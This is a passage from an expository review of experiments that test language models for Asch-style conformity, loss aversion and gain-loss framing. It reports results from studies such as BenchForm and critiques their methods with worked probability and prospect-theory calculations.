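Asch's students heard individual people answer one after another, whereas a judge model that reads "90% of people" gets only a total. To reproduce Asch's setup in a prompt, experimenters list answers from several invented participants, who in the basic version all choose the same wrong option. The model sees a question, its options, and lines such as "Participant 1: C" and "Participant 2: C", then a request for its own answer.

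A list of scripted participants' answers describes a handful of people who all agree, whereas a sentence about "most people" describes a large population in which some don't. The experimenter can change the size of the group, add a dissenter, or show how the participants did on earlier questions. The list also repeats the cued answer once per participant, so a model might choose it just because it keeps appearing.

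Adding opponents increased the errors of Asch's students only until there were three, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). With three opponents, the students made errors on 33.3% of the comparisons.

### Groups with a track record

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model answers each question under five protocols:

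- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: six participants first give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: six participants first give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the prompt shows five earlier questions that the six got right, and they then give a wrong answer to the current one.
- Doubt: the prompt shows five earlier questions that the six got wrong, and they then give the right answer to the current one.

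Wrong Guidance is the closest to Asch's experiment. For the three misleading protocols (Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt), the score is:

conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong with the group / questions right alone

The table gives this rate and the accuracy under the first three protocols, all in percent.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, six right answers | Accuracy, six wrong answers | Conformity rate, Wrong Guidance | Conformity rate, Trust | Conformity rate, Doubt |
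|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 95.1 | 78.7 | 27.5 |
| Gemma2-27B | 62.4 | 86.4 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1 | 85.2 | 51.6 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 84.9 | 56.8 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 65.6 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1 | 45.4 | 73.7 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |

Qwen2-7B followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Llama3.1-70B scored higher after the group gave six wrong answers than after it gave six right ones, so it seems to have moved away from the group's answer.

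The conformity rate also includes random changes, and most of Llama3-70B's rate under Wrong Guidance probably isn't conformity. The model changed 14.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, which was 9.6% of all questions. But its accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, so it must have corrected its answers to about 7.4% of all questions while six participants were recommending wrong answers.

The Doubt column needs even more care because the participants there give the right answer. A model that follows them scores 0, so a high score means it often rejected the right answer. In Weng and colleagues' main example of the effect of group size, which uses this protocol, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six to three. The model therefore became less likely to abandon a right answer, but this doesn't show that it became less likely to follow a wrong one.

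The format of the prompt may explain this result. The prompt attributes an answer to the model on each earlier question, and that answer is always correct. With a majority of six, the model sees five examples in which it disagreed with everyone, and continuing that pattern produces a wrong answer. On two-option questions about the order of adjectives, Llama3-70B scored 69.7% alone but 1.7% under Doubt, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With a majority of three, the other three participants were right on the earlier questions and are wrong now. A model that tracked each participant's record would still have good reason to choose the wrong answer, but the examples no longer show it disagreeing with everyone.

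GPT-4o's results under Trust are better evidence that group size matters. Its rate rose from 17.3% with a majority of three to 37.9% with six. Under Wrong Guidance, group size had little effect on Llama3-70B but a large effect on Qwen2-72B.

### One question asked a hundred times

BenchForm tests models on thousands of questions, a few times each. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) repeated a small set of questions hundreds of times, which let them measure how often a model gives each answer before and after it sees the group's answers. In October 2026 they tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

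The task is to fill in the blank in each of ten sentences, in the style of an old US college entrance test. One sentence describes hikers motivated by stories of a "______ view at the top". Each model first completes each sentence 100 times without being given options. The words it writes at least 5 times count as its own words. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then suggests words that fit the blank but that the tested model never wrote. Some mean nearly the same as the tested model's most frequent word, some share part of its meaning, and some mean something very different.

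Each multiple-choice question offers two of these words and two unrelated fillers. The model answers it 100 times alone, with the options in a random order each time. It then answers another 100 times after seeing the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 participants, who all choose whichever word of the pair the model chose less often alone. Both phases use the same 100 option orders, so a preference for the first option can't cause a difference between the phases. Every trial is a new conversation.

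The score is the conformity shift, which here is the increase in how often the model chooses the group's word. For the hikers' view, GPT-6 Sol always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" when there were no other participants. It chose "spectacular" 9 times out of 100 after one participant did, 99 times after two, and 98 times after ten. Because it never chose "spectacular" alone, these counts are also the shifts in percentage points.

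The table gives the average shifts with ten participants. The last column counts questions with a statistically significant rise for at least one group size.

| Pair of words | Shift with ten participants (points) | Questions with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent word and another of the model's own | 49 | 31 of 36 |
| Most frequent word and a near synonym it never wrote | 30 | 38 of 60 |
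| Most frequent word and a partly similar word it never wrote | 24 | 28 of 60 |
| Most frequent word and a distant word it never wrote | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Near synonym and partly similar word, neither ever written | 43 | 47 of 60 |

A single participant already shifted answers by 22 points towards another of the model's own words. For every type of pair that shifted at all, the average shift grew as participants were added, up to five, and changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. All six models conformed. With ten participants, the shift towards another of the model's own words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

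The models chose a filler in only 583 of 197,976 trials, so random errors caused by the longer prompt explain little of this shift. The method slightly exaggerates the shift when a model has no clear preference. If a model chooses each word half the time, the less frequent word in 100 trials will be chosen about 46 times on average, and a rerun would show a shift of about 4 points even without a group. The shift is also limited by how often a model chooses the word when alone. GPT-6 Sol chose "confusing" over "complicated" 39% of the time alone and always with ten participants, so its shift of 61 points was the largest possible.

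Whether a word is the model's own may not matter much. The last row of the table pairs two words that the model never wrote, yet the shift is larger than when a near synonym is paired with the model's favourite. How evenly matched the two options are may matter more.

That would also help explain the zero for distant words. A model that copied the most repeated word would have chosen distant words too, but the zero doesn't prove that the group had no influence. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" in 100 trials on its own, but chose it 96 times with five participants. Even if it would really choose "anxiety" 3% of the time on its own, the group raised the odds nearly 800-fold. The same increase would still leave a word that started with a one-in-a-million chance below 0.1%.

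One model shifted away from the group's answer, choosing "deserted" over "empty" 43% of the time when asked alone but only 2% of the time after five or ten participants had chosen "deserted".

### No conformity until the prompt names the experiment

In PsyAgentBench's version of Asch's experiment, five scripted participants give the same wrong answer about line lengths or invented strings of symbols before the model replies. Bose found that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b all conformed between 0% and 0.9% of the time when the prompt presented this as a routine group task. When the model was told it was taking part in a replication of the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120b conformed 83.3% of the time on the lines and 39.2% on the symbols, while the two Llama models still almost never conformed.

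In some replies, gpt-oss-120b identified the correct line and then gave the group's answer anyway. It may have taken the name of the experiment as an instruction to behave like a participant who conforms. If so, it exaggerated how often participants conform, since Asch's students gave the wrong answer only 36.8% of the time.

Describing the model as warm and cooperative had a similar effect on Llama 3.3 70B. When the experiment was named, Llama conformed 46.2% of the time on the lines but only 3.8% on the symbols, which suggests that it was drawing on training data about Asch's lines. Describing the model as sceptical eliminated conformity in all three models.

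Bose suggests that some of the conformity in other studies may occur because the prompt names the experiment and the model acts accordingly. That can't explain the shifts on the fill-in sentences, because Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's prompt doesn't mention Asch, conformity or psychology.

The most likely reason for the difference is how clear the right answer is. Only one line matches in the line task, while both "breathtaking" and "spectacular" suit a view in the fill-in task. The frontier models also ignored the group in the fill-in task when one option was clearly worse.

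In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open models on nine tasks. Seven scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, and the experimenters scored only questions the model had answered correctly alone. The models switched to the group's answer 13.3% of the time on average, or 6.7% when asked to reason first. Each model tended to conform more on tasks that the other 11 models found harder (average rank correlation 0.48).

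Part of that correlation may come from random changes, which are more common on hard questions. A list in which the participants disagree would show how many changes are random.

The studies also used different models. Running the line task on the six frontier models and the fill-in task on gpt-oss-120b would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

### Better information or an audience

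Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat the others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along with the group to be accepted or avoid conflict. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking whether a group of 20 should display an apple or a banana in a room, a question with no right answer.

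The prompt gives the model a private preference for one fruit and says that several colleagues prefer the other. To test for normative conformity, the experimenters changed one sentence to say either that the ballot is secret or that everyone can see how the model voted. The colleagues' opinions are the same in both versions, so they provide no more evidence about the fruit when the vote is public. To test for informational conformity, the prompt says either that the colleagues have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, or that they haven't.

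Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public vote, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models conformed more when the colleagues had seen the room. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform more in any of these tests.

Bito and colleagues collected 120 answers per condition, but mostly at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, so many of the answers probably repeat one another and provide less evidence than 120 independent answers would. They also described the model's preference as "private" in the prompt, which hints that its public vote might differ.

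Even if the effect is general, it isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who mildly prefers apples may sensibly go along with colleagues they will work with again, but it would be a mistake to go along with them on a diagnosis for the same reason.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe shifts towards a model's own words as informational and shifts towards words it never wrote as closer to normative. But their prompt has no audience, and the group's choice of a near synonym is still some evidence about which word is most appropriate. Isolating normative conformity requires changing who sees the answer while holding the evidence constant.

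### When following the group is rational

How much evidence a unanimous group provides depends on how its members reached their answers. Suppose a question has two options, each participant is right with probability r, and they answer independently. If n participants agree, and the model had no preference beforehand, the odds that they are right are:

odds = [r / (1 − r)]<sup>n</sup>

With r = 0.7 and n = 5, the odds are (7/3)<sup>5</sup>, or about 69 to 1. The prompt would look the same if four participants had copied the first, but then there would be only one independent opinion and the odds would be 7 to 3.

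As with a reported majority, a model that already favours the other option should switch only when these odds exceed its own odds of being right:

| Participants who agree | Odds if independent | Follow if less sure than | Follow if all copied the first and less sure than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% | 70% |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% | 70% |
| 10 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% | 70% |

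Participants who answer in turn and hear one another fall between these extremes. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, explains why their answers soon stop adding information. If the first two people choose the same option, a third who reasons correctly will choose it too, whatever her own evidence, and so will everyone after her. In the survey's model, a person whose own evidence conflicts with one earlier choice tosses a coin. With r = 0.7, the odds that two matching choices are right are 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, and they stay there even if eight more people agree. A shift that levels off after a few participants, as it did for Asch's students and the frontier models, may therefore be reasonable.

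The formula can also go badly wrong when participants don't answer independently. Asch's control group judged 99.3% of the lines correctly, which gives odds of about 142 to 1 in favor of a student's own answer. Seven independent people who are each right 70% of the time would give odds of 377 to 1 against it, so by the formula the student should have followed them. But seven people are much more likely to misjudge an easy line in the same way because of a joke, a misunderstanding or a script than by accident. When the right answer is obvious, a unanimous wrong answer is good evidence that the participants aren't answering independently, and it is sensible to ignore them.

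Adding a dissenter helps test whether a model conforms because it treats the other participants' answers as evidence. If six independent participants agree and a seventh disagrees, the dissenter cancels out one of the six, and the odds still favor the majority's answer by 69 to 1. The dissenter should make little difference unless the model was already very sure of its own answer. Yet among Asch's students, a single ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, which suggests that many had not been following the group because they took its answers as evidence.

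Soffer and colleagues tried this with models, telling each one which group it and the participants belonged to. When the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from that group barely changed conformity, which was 16.7% without the ally and 16.4% with one. That fits the calculation. But when the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%, even though a participant who gives the right answer shouldn't make the wrong one more convincing.

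They also found that models were more likely to follow a wrong majority that shared their group label. In one condition, they assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled the participants either Blue or Green, without giving the colours any meaning. The models followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2% of the time. The answers were equally good evidence in both cases, so the label alone accounts for the gap.

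Most conformity scores can't be interpreted as evidence of bias because the prompt doesn't specify how reliable the participants are or whether they saw one another's answers. The prompt should also specify whether anyone will see the model's answer, and the experimenter needs to know how often the model is right alone. The group should also be right in some trials. When Weng and colleagues told Llama3.1-405B to think independently, its conformity rate under Doubt fell from 43.2% to 34.9%, but the share of its mistakes that it corrected after six right answers also fell, from 29.0% to 13.2%.

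If the prompt includes that information, the calculation shows when a model should change its answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and five participants who are each right 70% of the time choose the other option. It should switch if they answered independently and keep its answer if four of them copied the first. A model gives the group too much weight if it switches in both cases and too little if it never switches.

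## Even-odds gambles and gain or loss wording

Experimenters measure loss aversion by offering many bets and finding the point where a person or model stops accepting them, because a single bet has no correct answer.

Each bet is a coin toss that wins an amount G or loses an amount L. An agent that weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains values the toss at (G − λL) / 2, which is zero when

G = λL

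An agent with no reason to prefer accepting or rejecting a gamble should accept it about half the time. If a model accepts an even-odds gamble half the time when it could win $110 or lose $100, its loss-aversion coefficient λ is 110 / 100 = 1.1.

A single pair of amounts isn't enough, because a model that dislikes betting in general would also want more than $100. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, therefore varied both amounts from $5 to $14, which gives 100 different bets. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

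probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(b₀ + b₁G + b₂L)</sup>)

The probability of accepting a bet is 50% along the line G = −b₀/b₁ − (b₂/b₁)L. The slope, −b₂/b₁, is λ. The intercept, −b₀/b₁, is a fixed extra gain that any bet must offer before the model accepts it. Tak and colleagues compare it to an entry fee.

Suppose the fitted line is G = 2 + L. The model is indifferent to a bet when the gain is $2 more than the loss, but λ is 1 because each extra dollar of loss takes only one extra dollar of gain to offset. An experimenter who tested only a $5 loss would find indifference at a $7 gain and report a λ of 1.4. With only a $14 loss, the reported λ would be 1.14.

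With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen3-4B had a λ of about 1. The grid of 100 bets makes this easy to distinguish from strong loss aversion. An agent with a λ of 1 and no entry fee would accept the 45 bets in which the gain exceeds the loss, while one with a λ of 2.25 would accept only four.

The method fails when a model's answers don't depend sensibly on the amounts. When the prompt told Qwen3 to act afraid, it refused every bet, so there was no 50% line from which to estimate λ. For several models without reasoning, the fitted curve implied that a larger possible loss made them more likely to accept. Tak and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand the task, not as a preference.

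### Risk aversion and the habit of refusing

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, gives a fuller account of such choices. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they have now. A common version of its value function is:

value of a gain x = x<sup>α</sup>

value of a loss x = −λx<sup>α</sup>

When α is below 1, sensitivity to each extra dollar falls as amounts grow. With α = 0.5, a gain of $25 has a value of 5 and a gain of $100 has a value of 10, so four times the money has only twice the value. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 for people.

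The value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. (The full theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities.) A choice rule then turns values into choices:

probability of choosing the gamble = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−μ(value of gamble − value of sure option)</sup>)

The parameter μ measures how consistently a model chooses the option with the higher subjective value. A model with a high μ nearly always does so, and one with a μ of 0 chooses at random.

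Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, even when the gamble can't lose money. It can look like loss aversion in a bet that mixes a gain and a loss. For example, someone with $400 who judges options by the square root of their final wealth would want a possible gain of about $114 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss. An experimenter would read that as a λ of 1.14, although the person has no special dislike of losses.

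A gamble with no possible loss separates risk aversion from loss aversion. Given a choice between $100 for sure and an even chance of a prize, the same person gambles only if the prize is at least about $211. Someone who is loss averse but not risk averse would gamble for anything over $200, because neither option involves a loss. Malberg and colleagues' loss-aversion test lacked this comparison.

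Adding a loss-only gamble makes it possible to tell more explanations apart. The table shows how four kinds of agent would choose between two options with the same average outcome.

| Agent | Win $5, or an even chance of winning $10 | Lose $5, or an even chance of losing $10 | Nothing, or an even chance of winning or losing $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse only (λ = 2, α = 1) | No preference | No preference | Refuses the gamble |
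| Curved values only (λ = 1, α = 0.5) | Takes the sure gain | Gambles | No preference |
| Judges by the square root of total money | Takes the sure gain | Takes the sure loss | Refuses the gamble |
| Always avoids gambling when averages are equal | Takes the sure gain | Takes the sure loss | Refuses the gamble |

The last two agents make the same choices here, but their choices would differ at larger stakes. The person with $400 wants only 13 cents extra to risk $10 but $14 extra to risk $100, whereas a fixed entry fee would be the same for both bets.

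Loss-only gambles alone can't measure λ, because λ multiplies the value of both options. Doubling λ has the same effect on those choices as doubling μ, so a strongly loss-averse model looks the same as one that chooses very consistently. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) ran into this problem in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* when they fitted prospect theory to 20 models. Several fits gave a λ of 1,000, the largest value allowed, alongside a μ of 1,000. The paper's main analysis replaces λ with separate consistency parameters for gains and losses.

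### Nine models and their exchange rates

Marks and Vollberg (October 2026) reported λ for nine models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants, who each made 30 mixed, 30 gain-only and 30 loss-only choices with amounts from £0.20 to £12. The estimates below come from the mixed gambles and allow α to differ between gains and losses.

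Because of those separate curves, λ alone doesn't determine the gain needed to offset a given loss. The last column shows that gain for a £5 loss, calculated from each model's fitted values. The human row uses Tversky and Kahneman's λ and α in the same formula.

| Model | λ | Gain that balances a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.10 |
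| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 2.25 | £12.60 |

Seven of the nine models require between £5.10 and £5.60, so their loss aversion is slight at most. The λ values for the other two, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, are not good evidence of how they weigh losses, because their choices depended least on the amounts. GPT-4o mini gambled 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower average. Llama 4 Maverick gambled 32% of the time when the gamble was better and 23% when it was worse, and the fitted curve described its choices less well than a constant gambling rate.

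Even a λ slightly above 1 may come from how a model breaks ties. When the gamble and the sure option had equal averages, most of the models usually took the sure option. In a second experiment, about buying stocks, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 often followed the averages almost perfectly but refused every bet whose gain equalled its loss. The fit gave a λ of 1.106 for several of these sets of choices. But a model with no loss aversion would make the same choices if it declined these bets. So would a model with any λ between 1 and the smallest gain-to-loss ratio it accepted, so Marks and Vollberg don't interpret the figure.

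The estimate also depends on how the experimenter presents the bets. In a fit to all three kinds of gamble, Kimi K2.5 had a λ of 1.07 when each bet came in a separate prompt, 1.18 when its earlier answers were visible, and 1.28 when all the bets came in one list. GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.005 and 1.04.

When asked how gains and losses would feel, most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. On a scale from −50 to 50, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about 50 and losses of the same size at about −26. This asymmetry was largely absent from the models' choices, and in the two models that Marks and Vollberg tested further, it mostly weakened or disappeared when the model could compare several outcomes. Asking models to rate their feelings about money is therefore a poor substitute for offering them bets.

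### Which human figure to compare

Marks and Vollberg compare the models with two human figures, 2.25 from Tversky and Kahneman's study of students and 1.96 from the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues. Psychologists dispute how general human loss aversion is, and other analyses give much lower figures. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) cite Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's meta-analysis of 17 studies, which found a λ of 1.31. They also cite Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data, which found a λ of only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order.

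The range of bets could matter because people may judge each bet partly against the others on offer. If the possible gains in an experiment run twice as high as the losses, someone who accepts roughly the better half of the bets will appear to have a λ near 2. The wording of the option to refuse also matters, as in the "$0 with certainty" experiment that Ert and Erev cite.

The seven models with usable estimates are far less loss averse than people if the human loss-aversion estimate is 1.96, and about as loss averse if it is 1.07. A fair comparison would give people and models the same bets, in the same order and with the same wording.

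### A majority inside a loss-aversion test

A prompt can change λ without changing the bets. In August 2026, Yechiam and Tarabeih described a fictitious experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, then offered them the bets from that experiment. Each of the six bets was a coin toss to win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version of the prompt, most participants had refused to risk $4 or more, and in the other, most had accepted every bet except the one with a $7 loss. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583.

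To estimate λ, the researchers divided $6 by the largest loss the model accepted and by the smallest it refused, then averaged the two ratios. The table gives the mean over 100 runs per condition.

| Model | Loss-averse majority, 10,583 people | Loss-averse majority, 43 people | Gain-seeking majority, 10,583 people | Gain-seeking majority, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.257 | 1.218 | 1.072 | 1.072 |
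| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.742 | 1.742 | 0.940 | 0.929 |

Qwen seems to have copied the majority's choices almost bet by bet. A model that accepts a $3 loss and refuses a $4 loss, as the loss-averse participants supposedly did, gets a λ of (6/3 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.75. A model that accepts a $6 loss and refuses a $7 loss, as the gain-seeking majority did, gets 0.929. This second model accepts every profitable bet and the fair one, and refuses the only bet that loses money on average, so its choices aren't really gain seeking.

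These prompts add a bandwagon cue to a loss-aversion test. They show, in terms of λ, how far a reported majority can move a model's choices, but not how the model weighs losses without being told what others chose. A control could report majority choices about something unrelated to risk, or report that participants split evenly on every bet.

Yechiam and Tarabeih regard the models' insensitivity to the number of participants as a failure of statistical reasoning. A smaller sample is weaker evidence. If 60% of 43 people refuse a bet, the margin of error is about 15 points, compared with 1 point for 10,583 people. But 60% is the obvious estimate in both cases if the model has no other information. The insensitivity is clearly a mistake only if the model already had a view of what people prefer, because the small sample should then have shifted that view less than the large one.

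Another of their experiments is better evidence that models follow other people's choices whether or not those choices reveal a preference. The prompt described two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do just to have more money. Both models still favoured the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as when people had given up money to get it.

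The researchers also gave the models published research to read. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after reading the abstract by Brown and colleagues, and 1.04 after reading the one by Yechiam and Zeif. The researchers conclude that papers about a bias can make models more biased, even when the papers call it a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, and a model could reasonably interpret this as a request to answer as the participants would have.

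With this method, a model that accepts every profitable bet and refuses the fair one gets (6/5 + 6/6) / 2 = 1.10, almost exactly the 1.09 that GPT-4o got without a paper. GPT-4o may therefore have had no loss aversion. When it answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, the reported majority affected only its answer to the fair bet, where following other people's choices is a harmless way to settle a tie.

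### The same outcomes in different words

A λ test changes the amounts at stake, while a gain-loss framing test changes only how the prompt describes the outcomes. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, which is the same as letting 400 die. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain programme when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths.

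In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested four scenarios of this kind, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote each scenario in both gain and loss wording so that a model's attitude to wildfires, for example, couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the wording. In some conditions, the models could read up to four of seven information cards about the options before choosing. The models made 11,519 choices in total.

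| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap (points) | Gap with up to four cards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 points. This gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the original wording and two paraphrases, depending on the model.

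The gaps may have been smaller with cards because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which pushed the models towards the safe option. The models already chose that option nearly every time under gain wording, so only the rate under loss wording had much room to rise. The gap would therefore have narrowed even if the models had remained just as sensitive to the wording. Cards that favoured each option equally would better test whether information makes models less sensitive to wording.

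Much of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak version with "400 people will die for certain". Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may have recognised the famous problem or reacted to the mention of death. The two wordings may also differ slightly in meaning, since saying that a programme saves 200 people leaves open whether others might survive. A stricter pair would state both numbers in both versions, for example "200 people live and 400 die", and change only their order.

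Framing can also affect advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or a loss. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

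None of Chandramouli and Gernand's models used extended reasoning, partly because Ge and colleagues had found reasoning models insensitive to gain-loss framing. That finding may not apply to pure rewording. Ge and colleagues score a model as perfectly consistent if it picks an option among gains as often as it rejects it among losses. This makes sense if the experiment turns each prize into an equal loss, because the better of two prizes then becomes the worse of two losses. But a model that shows the classic framing pattern, always taking the sure option among gains and always gambling among losses, would also get a perfect score.

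### When the story becomes an equation

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models stories with three options, one safe and two increasingly risky, all with the same average result. In one story, a coach chooses tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. The models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% in the gain version. The two configurations that reasoned at length, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, shifted between versions about as much as the others.

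However, the team is 15 points behind in the loss version and tied in the gain version. A coach who is that far behind has little to gain from protecting half a point, so a gamble makes more sense in the loss version regardless of the wording. In a story about changing careers, the effect reversed, and models made more safe choices in the loss version. The stories mostly show that models respond to the situation as well as to the numbers.

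Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options as bare mathematics, with a starting point at zero or below it. The effect disappeared. When the models could declare the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one, both chose the certain option in every valid answer.

Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language, but the mathematical prompt also specifies how to value the outcomes. It defines the value of a change as its size, V(Δ) = Δ, and requests the action with the highest expected value. In prospect theory's terms, that sets both α and λ to 1. Indifference is then the correct answer, and a model that strongly preferred safety in every story could still give it. A better test would keep the bare numbers, leave out the value function, and ask the model which option it prefers.

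### Strong framing with a λ near 1

In prospect theory, the framing effect in the disease problem comes from α, not from λ. Counting lives saved puts the reference point at everyone dying, so both programmes offer gains. Counting deaths puts it at everyone living, so both bring losses. With α = 0.88, the values are:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200<sup>0.88</sup> = 106 | 1/3 × 600<sup>0.88</sup> = 93 |
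| Deaths | −λ × 400<sup>0.88</sup> = −195λ | −λ × 2/3 × 600<sup>0.88</sup> = −186λ |

The certain programme has the higher value in the first row, and the gamble has the higher value in the second. λ multiplies both values in the second row, so the preference reverses even if λ is 1. If α were 1, the two programmes would tie under both wordings, however large λ was. A model can therefore have either a strong framing effect or loss aversion without the other.

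Rewording can make λ affect a choice if it turns a gain-only choice into a mixed one, as in the earlier example of a sure $50 or a coin toss for $110 or $10. With α = 1 and λ = 2.25, someone would accept the toss in that form, because it averages $60. If they received the $50 first and the toss could then win them $60 more or lose them $40, they would refuse it, because the $40 loss would weigh as much as a $90 gain.

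GPT-4o had a low λ of 1.09 in Yechiam and Tarabeih's control condition, yet it also showed a strong framing effect, as loss wording lowered its safe choices by 41 points. Curved values, as in the table above, may explain this, but the two tests also differ in how much the wording can matter. Most bets in a λ test have a better option that a model can find by simple arithmetic. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the options are exactly tied, so arithmetic doesn't favour either one and the wording can decide the choice.

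Raising the gamble's chance of saving all 600 people to 40% would help to separate these explanations. The gamble would then save 240 people on average, compared with 200 for certain. A model that uses the wording only to break ties should choose the gamble under both descriptions, as should a model with α = 0.88. A model with α = 0.5 would still choose the certain programme when the prompt counts lives saved. If a model's choices still differed greatly between the two descriptions, that would mean either that its value function is strongly curved or that the wording can change its choice even when the gamble saves 40 more people on average.
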